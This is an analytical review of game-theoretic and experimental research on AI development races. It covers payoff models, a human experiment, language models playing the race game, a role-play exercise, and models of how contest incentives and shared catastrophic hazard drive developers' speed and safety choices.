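The warning depends on the model measuring welfare only by the developers' average payoff. In the example, an expected loss to the public of just over 35 percent of the safe developers' earnings would make safety the better outcome again.

It also depends on the value of speed. Because the model averages payoffs per round, reaching the prize 1.5 times as fast makes it worth 1.5 times as much. If developers cared about the size of the prize but not when it arrived, two unsafe developers would win no more than two safe ones, and they would risk losing it. Safety would then be better for the pair at any p above zero but would spread only when p was above two thirds, so the innovation zone would vanish. The real value of speed presumably lies between these two cases. A medical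 breakthrough is worth more if it arrives in two years instead of three, but not necessarily 1.5 times as much.

For very long races, the paper concludes that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking, because the round payoffs matter more than the prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p), so safety is better for both only when p is above 0.5. But conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones whenever p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore act safely even though they would earn more if both were unsafe.

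This result depends a good deal on one entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one plays unsafe in every round after the first, yet the model assigns it no risk of a setback, as if only the winner could suffer one. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the excess caution would disappear.

### Developers with many rivals and developers with few

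In the basic model, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours.

A regular grid, on which every developer has four or eight neighbours, hardly changed the results. In scale-free networks, where most developers have a few rivals and a small number, the hubs, have a great many, unsafe play became much less common in the dilemma zone, although it did not disappear. The hubs were more inclined to safety than the other developers.

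A hub takes part in many races and adds up its earnings from all of them, so its neighbours tend to see it as successful and copy it. Its rivals soon become as safe or unsafe as it is, and an unsafe hub's earnings fall as a result. This is probably why hubs favour safety in a short race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit of the network almost disappeared.

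They then forced some developers to be safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In a short race within the dilemma zone, a few of these developers moved much of the population toward safety. In a very long race, forcing only the best connected of a thousand developers to be safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

The handful of frontier developers all compete with one another. This is closer to the fully connected case, where the network's structure does not help regulators influence the whole industry through its most prominent company. The result may apply better to the wider AI industry, where a few large companies compete in dozens of markets and small ones in a single market.

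### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report an experiment based on this game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. After every round, they saw both players' choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

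A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The round payoffs were the 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0 worked out above. From the fifth round on, a race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which made its expected length nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

Unsafe play carried a risk only at the end of the race, when a winner or tied player could lose all their earnings from it. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In a ten-round race with a 60 percent maximum, each unsafe choice added six percentage points to the risk.

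Domingos and Han also analyzed the case where players can only be always safe or always unsafe. Against either kind of rival, unsafe play is the better choice when the cap is below about 52 percent, and safe play is better when it is above about 92 percent. In between, as at 60 and 90 percent, the race is a stag hunt. At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because players do better when both are safe only if the cap is above about 13 percent.

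From the second round onward, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under both the 60 and 90 percent caps. The researchers had predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose unsafe development more often.

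The higher rate at 10 percent is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added that group after the first results surprised them. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in rates was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who started with unsafe development were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. This came from an exploratory analysis rather than a test planned in advance, but it agrees with many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

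The finding in the paper's title, that players turn unsafe when they fall behind, is less secure. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the odds of unsafe play were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates leaned the other way, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The two patterns are hard to separate because unsafe play puts players ahead, so habitual risk-takers often lead.

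Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher round payoffs. A group playing alone for the same payoffs would have helped separate the two.

People may also behave differently when the stakes are far higher than £2, and companies answer to boards, investors and regulators. A more serious difference from real races is that the setback could hit only a player who had been unsafe and who won or tied. Under the 90 percent cap, someone who started safe and then copied an always unsafe rival would stay half a step behind, run no risk and expect to earn 16.6 points. The rival would win the race but expect only 11.8 points, because it would probably lose everything. In a real race, a catastrophe that harms everyone would also harm the developer in second place. The tendency to match a rival's recklessness seems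 more likely to carry over to real races than the rates of unsafe play.

### Language models in the same game

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small, cheap versions. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, closest to GPT-5.4-nano.

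The next table shows rates of unsafe play under each risk cap for people and the five models with a full breakdown. The first row is the evolutionary model's forecast when players nearly always copy whoever earns more.

| Percentage of choices that were unsafe | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
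| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Neither people nor these models showed the collapse in unsafe play that the evolutionary model predicts at high risk. Domingos and Han could bring the prediction closer to human behaviour only by making imitation very noisy. At their best-fitting setting, a player has only a 62 percent chance of copying someone who earned 50 points more. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which incentives conflict than for predicting how often people will choose unsafe play.

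Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of one third suggests that it was also safe under the 60 percent cap. If so, it made the choice with the higher joint payoff in all three treatments, which is easier against a copy of itself than against a different player.

People differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, and people's games fell into all 11. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns that began with both players being safe, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the mix of cautious, reckless and retaliating players that produces it.

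When the researchers told AI models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference. If a company let an AI agent make such decisions, the wording of the agent's instructions might matter more than the company's position in the race.

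Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the theory suggests it would.

But the larger games also had different payoffs. The players still shared a benefit of 4 per round and paid 1 each for safety, so if everyone was safe, each player earned 0.33 per round with three players, earned nothing with four and lost 0.2 with five. The study also included no two-player games under matching conditions, so it cannot isolate the effect of adding a rival.

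In these larger races, GPT-5-nano behaved as the "falling behind" account predicts when it had no instructions about risk. It was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last. Under the boldest instructions the order reversed, with leaders unsafe 63 percent of the time and last-placed players 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players who are often unsafe become leaders, a problem that also makes the human data hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour hardly varied with its position.

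It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but unless researchers test them too, a safe choice could reflect either a calculation about risk or avoidance of the word "unsafe".

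### Role-playing a race

Players in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI, can talk, make agreements, spy and lie, none of which is possible in the versions of the game above. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's facilitators saw in 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

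Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among different kinds of AI and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes every team loses.

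The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Cooperation was difficult and usually came only when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety. Good endings nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

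These are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. A colleague who had not run any of the games collected their accounts separately before they compared them, but written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper gives no count of how often each pattern occurred. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Such players may race because they have read that companies will. On the other hand, they knew the dangers better than most people do and still found it hard to put safety first.

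The facilitators also noticed that several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. This fits poorly with a model in which the first developer to finish takes the whole prize and the winner's mistakes can't harm a careful loser.

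## How much comes from the prize and how much from shared risk

If several developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, each has two reasons to go faster than they would if they set their speed jointly. A developer gains by arriving before its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much of the excess speed comes from each. This matters for policy because sharing the prize would weaken the contest but leave developers ignoring the risk to others, while charging them for that risk would leave the prize in place.

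### What a month of delay is worth

The model has three developers. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months regardless of its choices, and 5 percent of that power always goes to safety research. Each developer decides once how to split the rest between capability research and customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, by contrast, the two firms can change speed at any moment.

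The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, at which point Gan assumes the danger is over. A developer that puts half its computing power into capability research takes 18 months to get from start to end. Better models speed up research, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

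With a research share of x, the period lasts

T = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)] months.

Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months, because research has diminishing returns and a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per month if none has happened yet, has two sources. A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of research at the 5 percent share cuts the later hazard rate to 36 percent of what it would have been. If H is the hazard rate summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

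Delay lets developers reach each stage knowing more about safety, but it also exposes them for longer to the danger of the models they already have. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month the value of a month. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, for a net value of about 0.0825. A month's delay by all three developers would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and they would have no reason to slow down even if they could all agree to it.

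The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, not estimates. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal that gives them "for the sake of example" and says its writers are highly uncertain. The same example assumes three companies and a system of outside risk assessment that cuts the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start and used the 40 percent to set the productivity of safety research. The 50 percent research share is Gan's own assumption.

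### The hurdle for slowing down

A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake. If there is none, each keeps a business worth 1, and the winner of a contest for commercial leadership gets a prize worth 3 on top. A developer's expected payoff is

chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (1 + 3 × chance of winning).

A head start makes a developer more likely to win but does not guarantee a win. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

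Suppose a developer considers arriving one month later. It loses 0.25 percent of its payoff because it values money sooner rather than later. Its chance of winning also falls by 1.67 percentage points, which lowers its expected prize money by 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected stake of 2. The developer weighs this total loss of 2.75 percent against the reduction in danger. Because it is only one of three sources of danger, its own delay brings just a third of the benefit of all three delaying by a month. It will slow down only if a month's delay by all three is worth at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent.

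A common rule, which is one limit that binds every developer, changes both sides of this calculation. If all three arrive a month later, nobody's chance of winning changes, and they save the whole value of the month. The only cost is the 0.25 percent. The hurdle for a racing developer is therefore 33 times as high as the hurdle under a common rule. For N developers, the racing hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

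where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the strength of the contest (7.5 percent a month), and π is the prize as a share of everything the industry has at stake (one half).

As developers slow down, each extra month removes less hazard, so it is worth less. They stop slowing down when the value of another month falls to their hurdle. The table shows the outcome for each combination of incentives.

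| Incentives | Hurdle, % a month | Research share, % | Length, months | Catastrophe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: contest, and each counts a third of its own hazard | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest, but each counts all of its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest, and each counts a third of its own hazard | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt at first. But computing power would grow about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06 percent of it would then be more than a developer's entire initial stock. Gan assumes that developers would keep buying chips at the same rate while their models barely improved. This is doubtful, because better models help pay for the chips. Shorter delays achieve much less. A common rule that could add no more than 12 months could lower the probability of catastrophe to 47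 percent at best.

### Why the answer depends on the order

Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and a common rule. But if developers already counted all the hazard they caused, removing the contest would lower the probability only from 33 to 6 percent, a drop equal to 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two cases, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

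The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its own hazard needs three times as much safety to make up for any loss, including a lower chance at the prize. Once the contest is removed, the factor of three multiplies only the small loss from discounting. The contest therefore appears nearly all-important if it is removed first, and much less important if it is removed last.

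Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers that probability to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 69 percent of the gap if counted first, but 44 percent on average, so shared hazard is the larger cause on average.

This shift follows from how Gan sets the contest's strength. Nobody has measured what a month's lead is worth to an AI developer. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and makes the contest exactly strong enough to produce that choice. When a month of delay is worth 8.25 percent, only a strong contest can explain why nobody delays. With a 25 percent risk, a month is worth 1.7 percent. Discounting and shared hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to account for only about 1 point.

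If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, developers would put at least half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed, so the contest explains none of this. This seriously limits the 91 percent figure, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues, reasonably, that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but a developer's choices depend on the risk its own leaders believe in. If they believe it is 10 percent, someone who assumed they believed it was 75 percent would blame competition for speed that came from optimism.

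The fit also fails if a full-speed race would last less than about 13 months. A shorter race has the same total danger spread over fewer months, so waiting adds more exposure. In a nine-month race, the loss from extra exposure is 6.4 percent a month instead of 2.6, while the benefit of extra knowledge is about the same as before. No contest strength then makes a 50 percent share a stable choice, and a developer whose rivals chose it would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If the contest keeps its original strength, developers in such a race put 95 percent of their computing power into research. The fit fails too if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from models already in use, because either condition makes delay less valuable.

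How much of the excess speed comes from the contest depends heavily on how dangerous a full-speed race would be. In Gan's variations, removing the contest as the first step closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap when the full-speed risk is 25 percent or more, but only 58 percent when the risk is 20 percent and 35 percent when it is 15 percent.

### Adding developers

The racing hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.25 percent with three, and 10.6 percent with four. With each newcomer, a developer counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. Two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Four developers put in all the computing power they have left after safety research, and the risk is 81 percent.

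Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms race harder when there are more of them, but in their model the firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's each new firm brings its own chips. However, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, so adding a fourth developer makes the other three less dangerous. This assumption helps isolate incentives but is not very realistic.

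If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.25 with three and 8.0 with four. The fourth developer makes the others slightly less hurried because the prize is a smaller part of what the industry has at stake. Total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five, because each is another possible source of disaster.

### Requiring more safety research

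A rule could require every developer to spend more on safety without limiting speed. Gan tests this by raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

As safety knowledge grows, a month of delay removes less hazard, so developers have less reason to wait. The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would cut the risk to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

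The model probably exaggerates how far developers would speed up. When they put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research, they have none left for customers. This doesn't lower their payoff, because Gan leaves out revenue earned during the race, but a real company would need that income. The AI Futures Project also proposes a 25 percent minimum for safety research, but combines it with a 70 percent minimum for outside customers. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so developers could not offset the extra safety by going faster.

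### Publishing every finding

In the model, if all developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even with no limit on their speed. They would advance together from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

If all three developers worked from the same findings, shared hazard would also stop causing excess speed. A developer working in private gets the full benefit of the time it saves but bears only a third of the danger it adds. With common findings, its research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much, because it supplies only a third of the total effort. The benefit shrinks in line with the danger, so each developer makes the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if only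 the contest disappeared.

Real releases are slower and less complete. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals' access to published findings. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. In Gan's contest, a four-month lead would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 1.35. Full publication is further away than these figures suggest, because they measure gaps between different companies' models rather than publication delays, and a model's parameters do not include the methods that produced it.

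Bostrom took the opposite view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader has only a small margin. Suppose an otherwise finished AI needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one in a close race would lose its lead to someone less careful. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom was more favorable to openness about safety techniques and about developers' goals.

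Gan and Bostrom disagree largely about whether one developer can take the last step alone. Gan assumes that no developer can make a private advance beyond what all of them know, so a developer that pauses has no lead to lose. Bostrom considered a case where developers share a great deal but one of them can still finish alone. Partial publication could then be worse than none. It would bring rivals level, which is when they cut safety most in the 2013 Oxford model with public capabilities, and it would still leave a prize for whoever took the last step in secret.

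### One developer holding back

If one developer adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of a smaller improvement:

| Research share of the restrained developer, % | Rivals' research share, % | Catastrophe if it acts alone, % | Catastrophe if all do the same, % |
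|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 |

Most of the improvement in the top row comes from the developer's own withdrawal. The risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not reacted. The two rivals do slow down, from 50 to 35 percent, but not to reciprocate. With one competitor gone, each already expects to win about half the time, so a further head start adds proportionally less to its payoff.

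A small act of restraint by one developer slows its rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each developer's business, where N is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. With three developers, the threshold is 3 times the value of each business. Gan assumes a prize of exactly that size, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals in Gan's model.

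A developer that holds back alone also lowers its own expected payoff. In the top row, it arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. By the payoff formula, each developer's expected payoff is 0.48 when all three race. If one holds back, its expected payoff falls to 0.38, while each rival's rises to 1.01. Under a common rule, each of the three would expect 1.59.

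A voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not last either. If one developer broke it by raising its research share to 3.1 percent, it would finish in 37 months instead of 69 and win the prize 85 percent of the time. Its expected payoff would rise from 1.59 to 2.72, although everyone's risk of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 16 percent.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

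In Gan's model, a developer that slows down removes some of its own share of the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes a race in which holding back does not reduce even that share. Tan starts from real options theory, in which the freedom to postpone an irreversible investment has value. Normally, a greater risk of failure is a reason to wait.

Two sides can each deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs I, and the AI works safely with probability q. If it does, it is worth W to the side that deployed it and nothing to the other. If it does not, both sides lose D. The payoffs are

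- for the side that deploys first: qW − (1 − q)D − I
- for the other side: −(1 − q)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever qW is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

If I = 10, q = 0.8 and D = 100, each side prefers to go first once W exceeds 12.5. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only when W exceeds 37.5, and it benefits the two sides together only above 62.5. At W = 25, the first to deploy expects to lose 10, but does so because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival went first. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which both sides rush to deploy at an expected loss.

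The result depends on what a side expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares going first only with going second, so the rival always deploys, and its AI is just as likely to fail as the side's own. If waiting could mean that nobody deployed, the choice at W = 25 would be between −10 for deploying and 0 for waiting, and the size of the disaster would matter again. A RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

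Tan's comparison also takes place at a single moment. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but the decision about who goes first does not depend on what the two sides would learn by waiting another month. In Gan's model, that learning is the only reason to slow down.

The size of the disaster matters again in Tan's formula when a side thinks its chance of success differs from its rival's. Suppose one side puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With D = 100, its expected loss from going second rises from 20 to 30, and the value of W at which it wants to go first falls from 12.5 to zero. It would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, and then the more they fear a disaster, the sooner each will move. A side that thought its rival was more careful would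 wait longer.

The two models differ on what would happen if a limited AI accident convinced everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought. Tan expects the race to continue, or to speed up if each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. In Gan's model, greater danger makes each month of delay more valuable, so developers competing for the same prize would slow down. Which prediction is better depends on whether a developer can expect its waiting to make a disaster less likely, or only to let a rival cause it.

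## When self-interest is enough to slow down

A developer has a reason to wait if its rivals will notice and wait too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. The firms care only about profit, and no law or contract binds them. Both may still slow to a safe pace, depending on how dangerous the technology is and how much they earn by moving faster.

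### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The risk disappears if the threshold catches up.

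If a firm has capability A₁ and its rival has capability A₂, the firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so both firms gain when they advance together. Firms discount later profits at a rate r. Development costs them nothing, and neither pays for safety research.

Take two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed g and staying safe forever, each firm's future is worth

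1/[r − g(α − β)]

per unit of current profit. If both race, it is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + h],

where h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would lower the value of racing as much as the actual hazard does.

The main theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the firms and the threshold now stand:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), universal racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms at the safe pace forever.
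- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

Both cutoffs come from comparing growth rates. Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so the pair gains from racing only if the hazard is smaller than the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so the leader compares the hazard only with the growth it would give up by slowing down.

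With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table adds r = 3.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Pacing |

### Low, middling and high danger

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer permanent racing to permanent pacing. The game is then a deadlock, so the firms would turn down an agreement to pace even if someone could enforce it, and everyone else would bear the harm from racing.

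A hazard rate low enough for firms to prefer racing can still be very dangerous for the public. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace. Both then prefer racing whenever the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year. At 4 percent a year, the chance of disaster within 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also proved that if the firms discount the future heavily enough, no scheme of threats and promises based on past behavior can keep them from racing when the hazard rate is below the threshold.

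In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the safe pace, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces too, but only 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume. Racing throughout is worth slightly more than that, at 0.3448.

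That narrow margin depends on the follower being able to run at full speed whatever the leader does. But followers often learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. If the follower in the example could reach a speed of only 0.75 while the leader slowed down, the leader's slowdown would be worth 0.357 even against a rival that never cooperates. The upper cutoff would fall from 1.0 to 0.75.

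Above the upper cutoff, a leader slows down even if its rival never will. In this model, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a leader can remove the danger by itself while it leads. A firm level with its rival can also pause and let the rival take the lead, knowing the new leader will have its own reason to be careful.

Even then, the firms may already be too far past the threshold to choose a pause, since they would have to wait in danger, without growth, until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will wait if safety needs less than about 0.12 units of time to catch up, and will race forever if it needs longer. Racing together for 0.12 units raises their profits by only 13 percent, so they can become unwilling to pause quite soon after they pass the threshold. At a hazard of 1.5, they would wait up to 0.23 units.

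### The threat of renewed racing

In the middle region, a simple threat can hold both firms to the safe pace. Each firm keeps that pace as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that speeds up gets 0.345 instead of 0.400 if its rival responds immediately. The threat is credible because a firm does best to race when its rival is racing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat works if and only if each firm does at least as well when both keep the safe pace as when both race.

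Under a threat of permanent racing, if one firm mistakes a rival's burst of progress for cheating, both lose the benefits of pacing forever. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep an error from starting a cycle of distrust, though a firm that expects forgiveness also has more reason to cheat.

The threat also works only if there is time to carry it out. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI development would be more like a one-off game than a repeated one. A firm that expected to move out of its rival's reach within months, for instance through recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors), would have little to fear from a race that began afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms never reach a finishing line or win a final prize.

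Firms can also agree on arrangements that are unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh found that when α is greater than r + h, there are equilibria in which the two firms take turns developing beyond the threshold. Both firms earn more than they would from safe pacing, but outsiders bear more risk.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it raises the safe speed, so the firms give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.9, universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Gan found that better safety research leads racing developers to speed up. In Gan's model, however, safety research reduces the hazard at each stage of capability, and there is no safe speed for it to raise.

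However, faster safety progress may not remove the racing equilibrium if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance past the threshold. Racers pull away from safety more slowly when safety progress is faster, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less rewarding. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance. In the example, racing and pacing are both equilibria for κ between about 2.9 and 7.5 when g is 0.5, and between 2 and 4 when g is almost 1. At κ = 3, two firms that expect each other to race will both race, however closely safety research keeps up.

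### When rivals see progress late

A developer can observe a rival's released models more easily than its internal ones. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag L, the time between when a firm has a model internally and when its rival can observe it. If a firm abandons the safe pace, its rival cannot respond until L units of time later. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if both firms race from then on.

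In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than a critical value L*. With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating with a lag of L is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

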